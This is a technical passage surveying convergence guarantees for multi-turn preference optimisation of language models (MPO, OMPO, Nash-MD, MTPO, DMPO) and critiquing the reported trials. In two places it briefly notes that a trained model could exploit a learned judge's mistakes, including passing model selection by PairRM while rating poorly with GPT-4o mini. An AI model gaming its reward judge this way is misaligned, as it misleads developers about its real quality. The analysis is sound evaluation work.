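Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, note that averaging large neural networks is usually not feasible. The version of MPO that Wu, Viano and colleagues run on language models returns the last policy. Their gridworld test measured the exploitability of the current policy after each update, so it gives some evidence about final policies, which the theorem doesn't cover. But plain MPO also reached low exploitability in that test, though slowly. Since plain exponential-weights updates spiral away from an equilibrium that mixes all the answers, the test's random games probably produced little of the circling that optimistic updates are meant to suppress.

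For single answers, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the last policy of the optimistic exponential-weights method converges if the equilibrium is unique. They gave no explicit rate, and their proof needs extremely small steps. Wei and colleagues proved under the same assumption that any step size up to $\tfrac18$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(z^* \,\|\, z_t) \le C_3\,(1+C_4)^{-t},$$

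where $z_t$ is the pair of policies after $t$ updates and $z^*$ is the equilibrium. This is called *linear convergence*, because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line. The constants $C_3$ and $C_4$ depend on the table of payoffs.

The proof uses a potential that never rises and that falls further when the policies move further, together with the fact that policies far from equilibrium must move a lot. This gives an error that is proportional to $1/t$ at first and decreases exponentially once the policies are close enough to $z^*$.

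The result is stronger for optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which uses squared distance and projections. Wei and colleagues prove that it converges linearly in any bilinear game over polytopes, even with many equilibria. Occupancy measures form a polytope, so this covers the multi-turn preference game, although the projection can't be computed for real conversations. The polytope's flat sides matter, because in a bilinear game whose allowed set has a curved boundary, the squared distance to equilibrium shrank no faster than $1/t^2$.

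The guarantee is less general for the entropy-based updates that suit language models. It requires either a unique equilibrium or, as in Chen, Zhou and colleagues' theorem, an equilibrium that gives every answer a positive probability.

### How slow it can be

Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, show how bad the constants can get. In their example the first player picks a row, the second picks a column, and the first pays the second the number in the table:

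| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | $\tfrac12+\delta$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the first player picks row 1 with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, which is close to 1 if $\delta$ is small, and the second player picks column 1 slightly less than half the time.

Early in training, the first player comes to favor row 1 and the second drifts towards column 2. Column 1 then becomes the better choice, but by at most $\delta$ per update, so the second player needs about $1/\delta$ updates to return to an even split. Row 1 does better throughout that time, and the exponential-weights rule adds up its whole lead. When row 2 becomes the better choice, the first player needs about another $1/\delta$ updates to cancel that lead, and meanwhile the second player moves well past the equilibrium.

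Cai and colleagues prove that, for every small $\delta$, the duality gap still exceeds a fixed constant at some update numbered at least $c/\delta$, where $c > 0$ does not depend on $\delta$. So no single convergence rate can hold for all games of a given size. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' theorem because each of these games has its own linear rate, but those rates can be arbitrarily slow.

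With squared distance, the last policy's duality gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, with constants that depend only on the size of the game. A projection stops at the edge of the allowed set and discards any further lead, so the player can change direction immediately, whereas the entropy-based update never reaches the edge and therefore retains every lead.

Cai and colleagues' game isn't symmetric, but the same thing happens in a preference game when one majority is narrow. Take the earlier variant of the running example in which AD beats AC only 51% of the time and the equilibrium almost never plays B. We can again treat the three conversations as single answers and start from equal weights, now with $\beta = 0.1$. At this step size the path is nearly continuous, which gives these approximate figures:

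| Updates | AC | AD | B | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.13 |
| 200 | 85% | 14% | 0.4% | below 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 50% | about $e^{-34}$ | 0.005 |
| 3,800 | 14% | 85% | 0.4% | 0.28 |

For nearly 2,000 updates the policy appears to have converged. AD slowly replaces AC because of its one-point edge, while B keeps losing to AC and its probability falls almost to zero. Once AD is in the majority, B is the best reply, but its probability has to grow back from $e^{-34}$. By update 3,800, an opponent that always plays B wins 78% of the time against the current policy. The average of all the policies up to then has an exploitability of at most about 0.003.

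If AD beats AC only 50.1% of the time, the peak comes after about 38,000 updates. The loops eventually shrink. Near equilibrium, cutting the distance to it tenfold takes about 14,000 updates in the original example and about 230,000 in the 51% version. A three-round run would end long before this behavior appears, so the example matters for long training. It also shows the risk of judging a run by whether its exploitability has stopped changing.

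### Adding a permanent penalty

The main remedy is to solve the KL-regularised game, with a penalty of strength $\tau$. Its equilibrium policy is unique because the penalty's curvature leaves only one best response to any opponent. In a zero-sum game, if $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ were both equilibrium policies, both would be best responses to $\pi_1$, so they must be equal. Shani and colleagues prove uniqueness for whole conversations, with the penalty summed over the turns.

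The penalty also makes the last policy converge. Write $\pi_\tau^*$ for the equilibrium of the penalised game, and suppose the policy follows the exponential-weights rule in very small steps. If $s$ is the number of updates times the step size, then for single answers

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau^*\,\|\,\pi) = -\tau\,\big[\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau^*\,\|\,\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\tau^*)\,\big].$$

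The preferences drop out of this equation because, in a symmetric game, they only move the policy around the equilibrium. Without a penalty, the right-hand side is zero and the policy circles the equilibrium at a constant divergence. The penalty pulls the policy toward the equilibrium, and the divergence falls at least as fast as $e^{-\tau s}$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.1, it falls tenfold within about 230 updates.

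Larger steps overshoot with or without a penalty, but the penalty's pull can offset the overshoot. Near the equilibrium of the original running example, the plain update spirals inwards if the step size is below about 0.6 for $\tau = 0.01$, or about 0.06 for $\tau = 0.001$. A penalised method therefore does not need optimism if its steps are small enough.

### Three algorithms for the penalised game

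Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, first blends the current policy with the reference and then updates the blend:

$$\pi_t^{\text{mix}} \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y)\; e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t^{\text{mix}})}.$$

The method also uses the blend as the opponent, so it doesn't need to store earlier policies. Munos and colleagues prove that the last policy's KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks as $1/T$. Their theorem applies to single answers, with exact win rates and a policy that has a separate probability for each answer.

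Shani and colleagues' MTPO applies nearly the same rule at every state of a conversation:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\eta\tau}\,\pi_t(a \mid s)^{1-\eta\tau}\, e^{\eta\, Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,a)}.$$

Here the opponent is the current policy, and $Q$ includes the penalties on later turns. At each update the divergence from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ and then grows by an error proportional to $\eta^2$. With a fixed step size, the bound stops improving once the two balance. With steps that shrink as $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, it keeps falling:

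$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau^*\,\|\,\pi_t) \le \frac{32\,H\,Q_{\max}^2}{\tau^2\,(t+1)}, \qquad Q_{\max} \le \max\{4\tau H \log(1/\pi_{\min}),\, 1\}.$$

The divergence is between distributions over whole conversations, and $\pi_{\min}$ is the reference policy's smallest nonzero answer probability. When the first term in the maximum is larger, $\tau$ cancels and the bound becomes $512\,H^3\log^2(1/\pi_{\min})/(t+1)$. A stronger penalty then doesn't improve the bound, because it also makes the penalties inside $Q$ larger.

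This $1/T$ rate is not comparable with OMPO's, because this theorem bounds a KL divergence and OMPO's bounds an opponent's advantage. Two policies' win rates against the same opponent can differ by up to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so the bound on the win-rate gap shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. With three turns, ten equally likely answers per turn and $\tau = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees that every win rate is within five percentage points of its equilibrium value only after about 15 million updates.

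The proximal point method is one way to get exponential convergence in the penalised game. For single answers, the calculation above then holds for steps of any size, and each update divides the divergence by at least $1+\eta\tau$. Optimistic and extragradient steps are practical approximations to the proximal point method.

Koriyama and Liang prove that a mirror descent method with a suitable step size converges exponentially. The rate depends on how poorly scores fit the preferences. They measure this by the largest error in the best approximation of the form $g(x)+f(y)$ to a table $U(x,y)$ of preference strengths. If $U$ is the win rate minus one half, the error in the running example is 0.33 and the largest entry is 0.4, so scores account for very little of the preferences. For three answers with Bradley–Terry scores 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the largest entry is about 0.1 and the error is only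 0.0003.

Choosing the right step size requires knowing this error, which is hard to compute exactly when there are many possible answers. When the error is small, two exact rounds of a natural best-response iteration capture nearly all of the effect.

### The equilibrium of a different game

These methods converge to $\pi_\tau^*$, which opponents may still be able to exploit in the original game. For any opponent $\mu$, the definition of the penalised equilibrium gives

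$$P(\mu \succ \pi_\tau^*) \le \tfrac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The further an opponent departs from the reference policy, the larger its advantage may be. If the opponent never makes an answer more than 100 times as likely as the reference does, its advantage is at most $4.6\,\tau$. This bound is 0.046 for $\tau = 0.01$, but 0.46 for $\tau = 0.1$, which is almost no guarantee.

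In the running example, exploitability is well below this bound. With a reference policy that gives all three conversations equal weight and $\tau = 0.1$, the penalised equilibrium plays AC 44% of the time, AD 33% and B 23%, and its exploitability is 0.024. With $\tau = 0.01$, exploitability falls to about 0.0014, but the pull towards equilibrium is ten times weaker.

The penalised game may also be the better one to solve. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) argues that a learned judge is accurate only for answers like those in its training data. An opponent that beats $\pi_\tau^*$ with unusual answers may be exploiting the judge's mistakes.

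If the original equilibrium is the goal, one can solve the penalised game, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. Let $\pi^*$ be an equilibrium of the original game. Because $\pi^*$ never loses on average, each round satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

In the running example with $\tau = 0.1$, the first round reduces the divergence from 0.044 to 0.009, and each later round cuts it to about a quarter of its previous value. This is the proximal point method again, with a penalised game to solve at each step. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets up the penalised game for an arbitrary reference policy, as this method requires. Each round needs its own inner training run, and the final policy is no longer tied to the original reference.

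### Noisy comparisons

All the rates so far assume exact payoffs. Real training uses only estimates, and extrapolation amplifies their errors. If two successive estimates have independent errors of equal variance, the optimistic combination $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ has five times the variance of a single estimate.

OMPO's $1/T$ rate depends on payoffs changing less as the policies change less. Estimated payoffs keep changing even when the policies don't, so the averaged policy converges only at the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate of plain mirror descent.

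The last policy can do worse. In the game $xy$, let $s^2$ be the total variance of the errors in the two players' gradients. For small steps, the optimistic method's mean squared distance from the solution settles near

$$\frac{\eta^2 s^2}{\eta^2} = s^2.$$

With noisy gradients, how far the players stay from the solution doesn't depend on the step size $\eta$, because the noise each update adds and the inward pull from optimism are both proportional to $\eta^2$. If each gradient has a standard error of 0.1, the players stay about 0.14 from the solution.

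A penalty of strength $\tau$ on both players changes this, because its pull is proportional to $\eta$. The mean squared distance then settles near $\eta s^2/(2\tau + \eta)$, which goes to zero with the step size. With $\tau = 0.01$, it is $0.83\,s^2$ for $\eta = 0.1$ and $0.05\,s^2$ for $\eta = 0.001$. I think this is a stronger reason for the penalty than the exact-payoff theory gives, since real training always has noise.

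Larger batches help as well. With a fixed step size and $n$ comparisons per estimate, the averaged policy's error is roughly the sum of terms proportional to $1/T$, $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt{nT}$. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, it is enough for both $T$ and $n$ to grow as $1/\epsilon$. This restores the fast rate in updates, but total comparisons still grow as $1/\epsilon^2$. No algorithm can avoid that in general, because estimating a win rate near 50% to within a standard error of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/(4\epsilon^2)$ comparisons, or 2,500 for a standard error of one percentage point.

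*Variance reduction* saves some of this work. The trainer measures the payoffs of one saved policy accurately, then estimates only how much the current policy's payoffs differ from them. If the same sampled conversations are used for both policies, most of the error cancels while the policies remain close. But each reused conversation must be weighted by how much more or less likely it is under the current policy, and these weights vary widely for long answers. If every token of a 100-token answer becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as likely.

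A learned judge that returns a probability also removes the randomness of single verdicts. The conversations the model samples are still random, and the judge still makes errors that no batch size can average away.

### Weights instead of probabilities

The preference game is bilinear in occupancy measures but not in a network's weights, so guarantees that rely on bilinearity do not apply to training the weights. Optimistic gradient methods do not restore those guarantees and can lead to the wrong solution.

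For example, let one player pick $x$ to minimise and the other pick $y$ to maximise

$$f(x,y) = \tfrac12 x^2 + 2xy + \tfrac12 y^2.$$

Optimistic descent-ascent converges to $(0,0)$ with any step size below $\tfrac13$, but $(0,0)$ is not an equilibrium. When $x = 0$, the second player's payoff is $\tfrac12 y^2$, which is lowest at $y = 0$, so that player would gain by moving in either direction. Plain descent-ascent spirals away from $(0,0)$. The optimistic method converges there because of the same damping that makes it converge in bilinear games.

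An optimistic method can also circle forever around a genuine local solution. Take $f(x,y) = xy + g(x) - g(y)$ with

$$g(x) = \frac{x^2}{40} - \frac{x^4}{24} + \frac{x^6}{150}.$$

At $(0,0)$ neither player gains by a small change. With a step size of 0.1, averaging the motion over one lap shows that players who start within a distance of about 1 of this point reach it, while those who start a little farther out end up circling it at a distance of about 2.

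Some conditions rule out such loops. Let $F(z)$ collect the two players' gradients at $z = (x,y)$, with the sign of the second reversed, so that a plain step moves along $-F(z)$. The *Minty condition* requires a solution $z^*$ with $\langle F(z), z - z^*\rangle \ge 0$ everywhere, which means that no small plain step leads away from $z^*$. The *weak Minty condition* tolerates some outward movement:

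$$\langle F(z), z - z^*\rangle \ge -\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|F(z)\|^2.$$

An optimistic step pulls inwards more as the step size grows, so a large enough step can make up for a small $\rho$. In the last example $\rho$ has to be about a quarter. A step size of 0.1 is too small to compensate, but by the same approximate calculation a step size of 0.25 removes the loop. So the usual response to unstable training, taking smaller steps, can be wrong here.

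The structure of the preference game does not guarantee that a network's weights satisfy either condition. The trap from the two-turn example also remains, because extrapolating from zero gradients gives another zero gradient.

### A guarantee for parameterised policies

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) proves a result about final policies that extends to parameterised models. It studies a different game, in which a policy maximises a helpfulness score while keeping a safety score above a threshold. The second player is a set of multipliers, one for each constraint. Each multiplier rises while the policy violates its constraint and falls while the policy more than satisfies it. The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model.

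The objective includes a KL penalty on the policy but no penalty on the multipliers, so only the policy's side of the game has curvature. Even so, the optimistic method converges linearly to the solution when the policy is a table of probabilities. The theorem assumes that scores are bounded, that the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability, and that some policy strictly satisfies all the constraints.

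For a policy with parameters $\theta$, they replace each exact update with a natural gradient step, which measures distance by the change in the policy instead of the change in the weights. The last policy then converges only to a neighborhood of the solution. The result has three further assumptions:

- Some policy that the parameters can represent satisfies the constraints with room to spare.
- A small change in the parameters changes the average log-probability of an answer by at most a proportional amount.
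- Every computed update lands, on average, within a fixed distance of the exact one.

The remaining error is $2(1-\rho^t)/(1-\rho)$ times a quantity that depends on the accuracy of the updates and the smallest answer probability. Here $\rho < 1$ is the factor by which the method shrinks the error at each step (a different $\rho$ from the one above). If $\rho = 0.99$, that quantity can be multiplied by up to 200, so slow convergence also makes the method more sensitive to approximation. The requirement on the smallest probability is severe for language models because long answers have tiny probabilities.

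The experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model differs considerably from the setting of the theorem. Li and colleagues updated the policy with a standard clipped reinforcement-learning method and extrapolated only the multiplier's gradient. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. Under those conditions, the optimistic version scored higher on helpfulness and safety, but the scores came from the same kind of learned models that guided training.

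A guarantee would be harder to extend to the preference game because both players are language models, and errors in one change the payoffs of the other. Implementations also tend to omit parts of the analysed updates. When Shani and colleagues trained their teacher models, they left out the term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one and relied on the reference penalty for stability.

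### The guarantees side by side

In this table, $T$ is the number of updates, and "exact" means exact payoffs with a separately adjustable probability for every answer.

| Setting | Method | What converges | Rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, no penalty | MPO, Wu, Viano and colleagues | Averaged policy, in exploitability | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Exact; all starting probabilities positive |
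| Conversations, no penalty | OMPO, Wu, Viano and colleagues | Averaged policy, in exploitability | $1/T$ | Exact; all starting occupancies positive |
| Single answers, no penalty | Optimistic exponential weights, Wei and colleagues | Last policy, in KL | Exponential, but arbitrarily slow in some games | Exact; unique equilibrium |
| Bilinear game on polytopes | Optimistic gradient with projections, Wei and colleagues | Last policy, in distance | Exponential, with constants that depend on the game | Exact; feasible projections |
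| Single answers, KL penalty | Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues | Last policy, in KL to the penalised equilibrium | $1/T$ | Exact |
| Single answers, KL penalty | Mirror descent, Koriyama and Liang | Last policy, to the penalised equilibrium | Exponential | Exact; step size matched to how circular preferences are |
| Conversations, KL penalty | MTPO, Shani and colleagues | Last policy, in KL to the penalised equilibrium | $1/T$ | Exact; one final verdict |
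| Scores with safety constraints | Optimistic primal-dual, Li and colleagues | Last policy and multipliers | Exponential | Exact; Bradley–Terry scores; constraints satisfiable with room to spare |
| The same, with parameterised policies | Optimistic natural gradient, Li and colleagues | Last policy, to a neighborhood of the solution | Exponential, down to a fixed error | As above within the model class; smooth log-probabilities; bounded update errors |

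## Training a language model this way, and what the trials showed

None of these guarantees covers training a real language model. For that, Wu, Viano and colleagues give a practical version of OMPO that keeps the optimistic formula but estimates each term from a few answers.

### One round of training

For each opening request, the current model $\pi^t$ first writes every answer in one complete conversation, which supplies the histories at which the trainer will compare answers. Taking histories from an existing dataset would require less computation, but *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) warns that a model trained on that dataset will be given different histories in use, because those histories include its own earlier answers. However, a single conversation covers only one path through the tree of possible conversations. A model that continues its own transcripts well but other models'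 transcripts badly was probably trained on too few paths.

The trainer then goes back to each turn and has the model write $K-1$ more answers to the same history, with $K = 5$ in the trials. In the algorithm as written, the model also continues the conversation from each new answer to the end, so that the judge can score the later turns. With five answers per turn, this takes 27 answers for a three-turn conversation and 230 for a ten-turn one. Scoring only the turn where the answers differ reduces these totals to 15 and 50, and Wu, Viano and colleagues did this in their main conversation trial. When all five answers win about half their comparisons, they are too similar for the model to learn much from them, and a higher sampling temperature may help.

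Next, the judge compares the five answers with each other. An answer's average chance of winning, $W_t(s,a)$, estimates its Q function against the current policy. In the theory, the opponents come from separate conversations, but here they all answer the same history. The two chances of winning in each comparison should add up to 100%, so the five averages should average 50%. If they don't, the judge's verdicts depend on the order in which it receives the answers.

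The trainer keeps the best and worst of the five and has the judge compare each with five answers the previous model gave, which produces a second win rate, $W_{t-1}(s,a)$. Reusing old answers saves computation, but after the first turn the two models have usually said different things, so an old answer may refer to something missing from the new conversation. Generating fresh answers with a saved copy of the previous model would avoid this.

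Finally, the trainer fits the new model by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi^t(a \mid s)} - \beta\,\big(2W_t(s,a) - W_{t-1}(s,a) - \tau\big)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that the trainer tunes (not the strength of a KL penalty, as before). Suppose an answer wins 70% of comparisons against the current model and 75% against the previous one. OMPO extrapolates the decline to 65%. With $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the target log-ratio is 0.15, which raises the answer's probability by 16%. MPO uses the 70% as it is and raises the probability by 22%. In the first round there is no previous model, so OMPO and MPO do the same thing.

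The squared loss averages out noise, because the best fit to many noisy targets is their mean. It doesn't remove systematic errors, and choosing the best and worst answers can introduce one. If the model hasn't changed since the last round and the judge always prefers the better of two answers, the best of five answers wins 90% of its comparisons within its own group, counting a tie with itself, but only 83% on average against five other answers from the same model. For the worst answer, the figures are 10% and 17%. OMPO extrapolates to 97% and 3%, although the model hasn't changed. This widens the gap between the two answers from 80 points to 93, which has the same effect as making $\beta$ 17% larger. The effect disappears if the judge's preference rises linearly with quality. A fair test of optimism should therefore also run MPO with a slightly larger step.

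### Where the procedure departs from the theorem

The denominator of the exact update sums over every possible answer, so the practical methods replace it with a constant. For MPO, Wu, Viano and colleagues set its logarithm to $\beta(H-h+1)/2$, which leaves the model unchanged when all comparisons are ties. If training scores only the current turn, this value must be $\beta/2$ instead. Otherwise it is $1.5\beta$ at the first turn of a three-turn conversation, and even an answer that wins every comparison loses probability.

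OMPO needs a different constant $\tau$. Averaged over the current model's answers, $2W_t - W_{t-1}$ equals one minus the current model's win rate against the previous model. If that win rate is 60%, $\tau$ should be about 0.4 when the steps are small. With $\tau = 0.5$, training lowers the probability of the average sampled answer, and the lost probability goes to answers that no one has judged. When this happens, the log-probabilities of the best and worst answers fall together.

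The same-history comparisons can do more damage. In the running example, they teach the model to follow A with D, which makes A a bad opening. The model ends up always playing B, so an opponent that plays A then C beats it 90% of the time. This happens from any starting policy that gives every answer some probability, even with exact win rates and complete continuations. Optimism doesn't help, because D's advantage over C is 20 points against every version of the model. The version of OMPO in the theorem compares separate conversations and approaches the equilibrium.

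Wu, Viano and colleagues justify the shortcut on the grounds that both players' histories come from the same distribution, but two independent draws from it usually differ. If a score determines the preferences, the better reply at the last turn is better against any opponent, so the shortcut changes only the margin. When preferences are circular, the shortcut can lead to the wrong reply, and circular preferences are the main reason to set up a game.

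Several other departures matter less or are harder to assess:

- The theorem uses smaller steps at earlier turns, while the practical version uses the same $\beta$ at every turn.
- The theory allows a separate policy for each turn. A single model loses nothing here, since the history shows which turn it is.
- The conversation trial ran for three rounds, and only the last two used extrapolation. Even the tightened bound for a small three-turn game was 290 updates.
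- Training returns the last model, not the average.

The largest departure is in the experimental settings, where the main conversation trial gave later turns a weight of zero. Each answer was therefore scored only on its chance of winning at its own turn, and the method solves a separate single-answer game for each conversation history.

### The conversation trial

Wu, Viano and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on multi-turn conversations from MT-Bench-101. Its 13 kinds of task include remembering earlier details, following a change of topic and defending a correct answer against a user who disputes it. PairRM, a small network that compares two responses, was the judge during training. Afterwards, GPT-4o mini rated each turn from 1 to 10.

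The baselines were DPO, SPPO and Step-DPO, which applies DPO to one step at a time. DPO and SPPO learned from comparisons of whole conversations, and the other methods learned from comparisons of answers at each turn. The table gives the average rating over the 13 tasks. The untrained model scored 6.223.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.361 | 6.327 | 5.391 |
| SPPO | 6.475 | 6.541 | 6.577 |
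| Step-DPO | 6.433 | 6.553 | 6.442 |
| MPO | 6.630 | 6.735 | 6.733 |
| OMPO | same as MPO | 6.736 | 6.776 |

MPO scored 0.20 points higher than Step-DPO in the first round, and 0.18 higher when comparing each method's best round. Both methods chose the best and worst of five answers at the same point in a conversation, so this is the cleanest comparison in the trial. It suggests that fitting the judge's win rates works better than DPO's loss, which depends only on which answer won. IPO, a single-answer method that also uses a squared loss and doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, reached 6.498 after one round.

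In the third round, DPO's rating on tasks where the first message gives instructions and later messages supply the material fell to 4.5, from 7.1 before training. For every method, Wu, Viano and colleagues tried several settings and kept the model with the highest win rate against the untrained model according to PairRM, which had also guided training. A model that had learned to exploit PairRM's mistakes could pass this selection and still get low ratings from GPT-4o mini.

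The evidence that the optimistic update helps is weak. OMPO led MPO by 0.001 points in round two and 0.043 in round three. In round three, it scored higher than MPO on eight tasks and lower on five. One task, defending a correct answer, accounts for about 85% of the net gain, and OMPO's average lead on the other 12 is only 0.007. MPO's score on that one task rose from 4.99 to 5.14, then fell to 4.83 over the three rounds, so scores there can change by up to 0.3 points between rounds even without the optimistic update.

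Wu, Viano and colleagues report no error bars for these ratings. If the ratings of single conversations had a standard deviation of 2 points, it would take about 17,000 conversations per model to distinguish a gap of 0.043 from zero at two standard errors. Fewer would be enough if the models answered the same requests and their ratings rose and fell together. This calculation covers only the variation due to the choice of conversations. Training the same model again with a different random seed could also change the average, and measuring that effect would require repeated runs.

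This isn't evidence against the theorem either, since three rounds are too few for plain and optimistic updates to differ much.

The reported step sizes are hard to reconcile with the improvement in ratings. Wu, Viano and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With $\beta = 0.1$, an exact MPO update moves at most 2.5% of the probability at any history. If the favored answers scored three points more than those they replaced, the average rating at that turn would rise by less than 0.1, but the first round raised the overall average by 0.4. One possible explanation is that the trials used a different convention for $\beta$. One formula in the preprint multiplies the KL cost by $\beta$ instead of dividing it by $\beta$, which would make $\beta = 0.1$ a step size of 10. Another is that the network moved much further than its targets. Anyone repeating the trial should record the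 actual log-ratios after each round.

### What the trial says about planning

MPO's first-round advantage over SPPO seems to come from judging each turn separately. In an ablation where the judge compared only finished conversations, MPO's first-round score fell from 6.630 to 6.459, about the same as SPPO's 6.475.

Wu, Viano and colleagues blame the noise that unrelated later questions add to a verdict given at the end. The results on individual tasks fit this explanation fairly well. End-only feedback did better on four tasks: general reasoning (by 0.28 points), correcting a mistake (0.15), keeping the user engaged (0.05) and mathematical reasoning (0.03). In most of these, a later turn depends heavily on earlier ones. End-only feedback did worse on the other nine tasks, including changes of topic. The smaller differences mean little because they come from a single run, but the pattern suggests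 the best kind of feedback depends on how closely the turns are connected.

Scoring all the remaining turns made little difference to MPO's final win rate, but it helped slightly in the first two rounds. This comparison is the conversation trial's only direct test of looking ahead, and it was run under unfavorable conditions. The user's messages come from the benchmark and don't change with the model's answers, so a model that asks which San José the user means gets the next scripted message instead of an answer. Clarifying questions and other attempts to improve later turns can hardly help in such conversations.

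Fixed messages also cause problems on tasks where the user comments on the last answer. MT-Bench-101 normally supplies the earlier answers too, but in this trial the model wrote its own, so the scripted user may complain about a mistake the model never made. This may be one reason all the methods scored poorly on correcting mistakes, between 3.4 and 4.5.

The preprint doesn't describe a separate set of training conversations. If the model was trained and tested on the same opening requests, the scores show how well it learned to handle those requests, and its gains on new ones could be smaller.

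### The mathematics trial

The second trial treated each step of a mathematical solution as a turn. Wu, Viano and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 10,795 problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH dataset. The judge was a Llama-3-based model that compares two answers.

| Method | Help during training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 85.6% | 55.4% |
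| Step-DPO | GPT-4 finds the first wrong step | 86.8% | 58.4% |
| Step-DPO | Llama-3-based judge | 87.5% | 56.2% |
| MPO | Llama-3-based judge | 87.3% | 57.9% |
| OMPO | Llama-3-based judge | 87.8% | 57.9% |

OMPO did about as well as the version of Step-DPO that relied on GPT-4. This is useful because comparing two solutions is easier than locating an error, and OMPO didn't need the correct answers to the training problems. OMPO has the higher average of the GSM8K and MATH percentages, but Step-DPO solved about 12 more problems in total across the 1,319 in GSM8K and the 5,000 in MATH.

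The scores of OMPO and MPO differ by six problems on GSM8K and are equal on MATH. On GSM8K, sampling alone gives one model's score a standard error of about 12 problems. Training lasted two rounds, so extrapolation affected only one of them.

Per-turn feedback made almost no difference. With verdicts on the intermediate steps, MPO scored the same on GSM8K as it did with verdicts on the finished solution, and solved about seven fewer problems on MATH. Wu, Viano and colleagues used verdicts on finished solutions in the main trial because the last state contains the answer. But they note that a wrong step can still lead to a correct answer, in which case a verdict on the finished solution can't distinguish sound reasoning from luck.

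### Older models and newer trials

Both base models were small and are now more than two years old. Small models have plenty of room to improve on simple tasks, so the gains may not carry over to stronger models. The conversation trial dates from a 2024 workshop paper, *Multi-Step Preference Optimization via Two-Player Markov Games*, in which Wu, Viano and colleagues tested their methods on MT-Bench-101 alone. The abstract of the published version presents OMPO as the main method and cites the same two kinds of test.

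More recent work on long interactions often uses a different source of feedback. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) trains agents to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. Automatically written programs, called verifiers, score each attempt, and training uses pairs of attempts at the same task, with the higher-scoring one as the winner. Because every preference comes from a score, preferences can't form circles, so there is no need for a game to handle them. The training method, Direct Multi-turn Preference Optimization (DMPO), doesn't use one. The trial aimed to test whether the verifiers give useful feedback, so it provides little evidence about how DMPO compares with OMPO.

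### DMPO: one formula for whole conversations

The normalising term that cancels in single-answer DPO depends on the state. Two conversations pass through different states, so their terms do not cancel.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, get around this with occupancy measures. Their objective rewards good state-answer pairs and penalises the KL divergence between the new occupancy measure and the reference one. If we ignore the flow constraints, the solution is

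$$d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},$$

with the same $Z$ for every state. The Bradley–Terry model then compares the total scores of two conversations. If they have the same number of turns, $Z$ cancels. For conversations of different lengths, Shi, Yuan and colleagues divide each total by its discounted length, which turns the totals into averages.

The user's reply probabilities cancel too. What remains is DPO with a weight on the log-ratio at each turn. Counting turns from $t = 0$, the weight in a conversation of $T$ turns is

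$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For three turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. Early answers count more because they affect the probability of reaching everything after them. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the first answer receives any training. In the OMPO trial, by contrast, $\gamma = 0$ meant that every answer was trained for its own turn alone.

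DMPO trains on a fixed set of conversation pairs, without a judge, an opponent or new conversations. Its weakness is that the solution above may not correspond to any policy. Suppose the reference policy in the running example makes every choice with probability one half, and only AC earns a reward, equal to $\beta\log 2$. Before the common rescaling, the formula doubles the occupancy of AC from 0.25 to 0.5 and leaves A at 0.5 and AD at 0.25. The occupancies of AC and AD then add up to 0.75, although only 0.5 of conversations opened with A. Shi, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may be unattainable and describe their loss as a good approximation. OMPO's exact update avoids the problem by staying within the flow constraints, which is also why it needs a value for every state.

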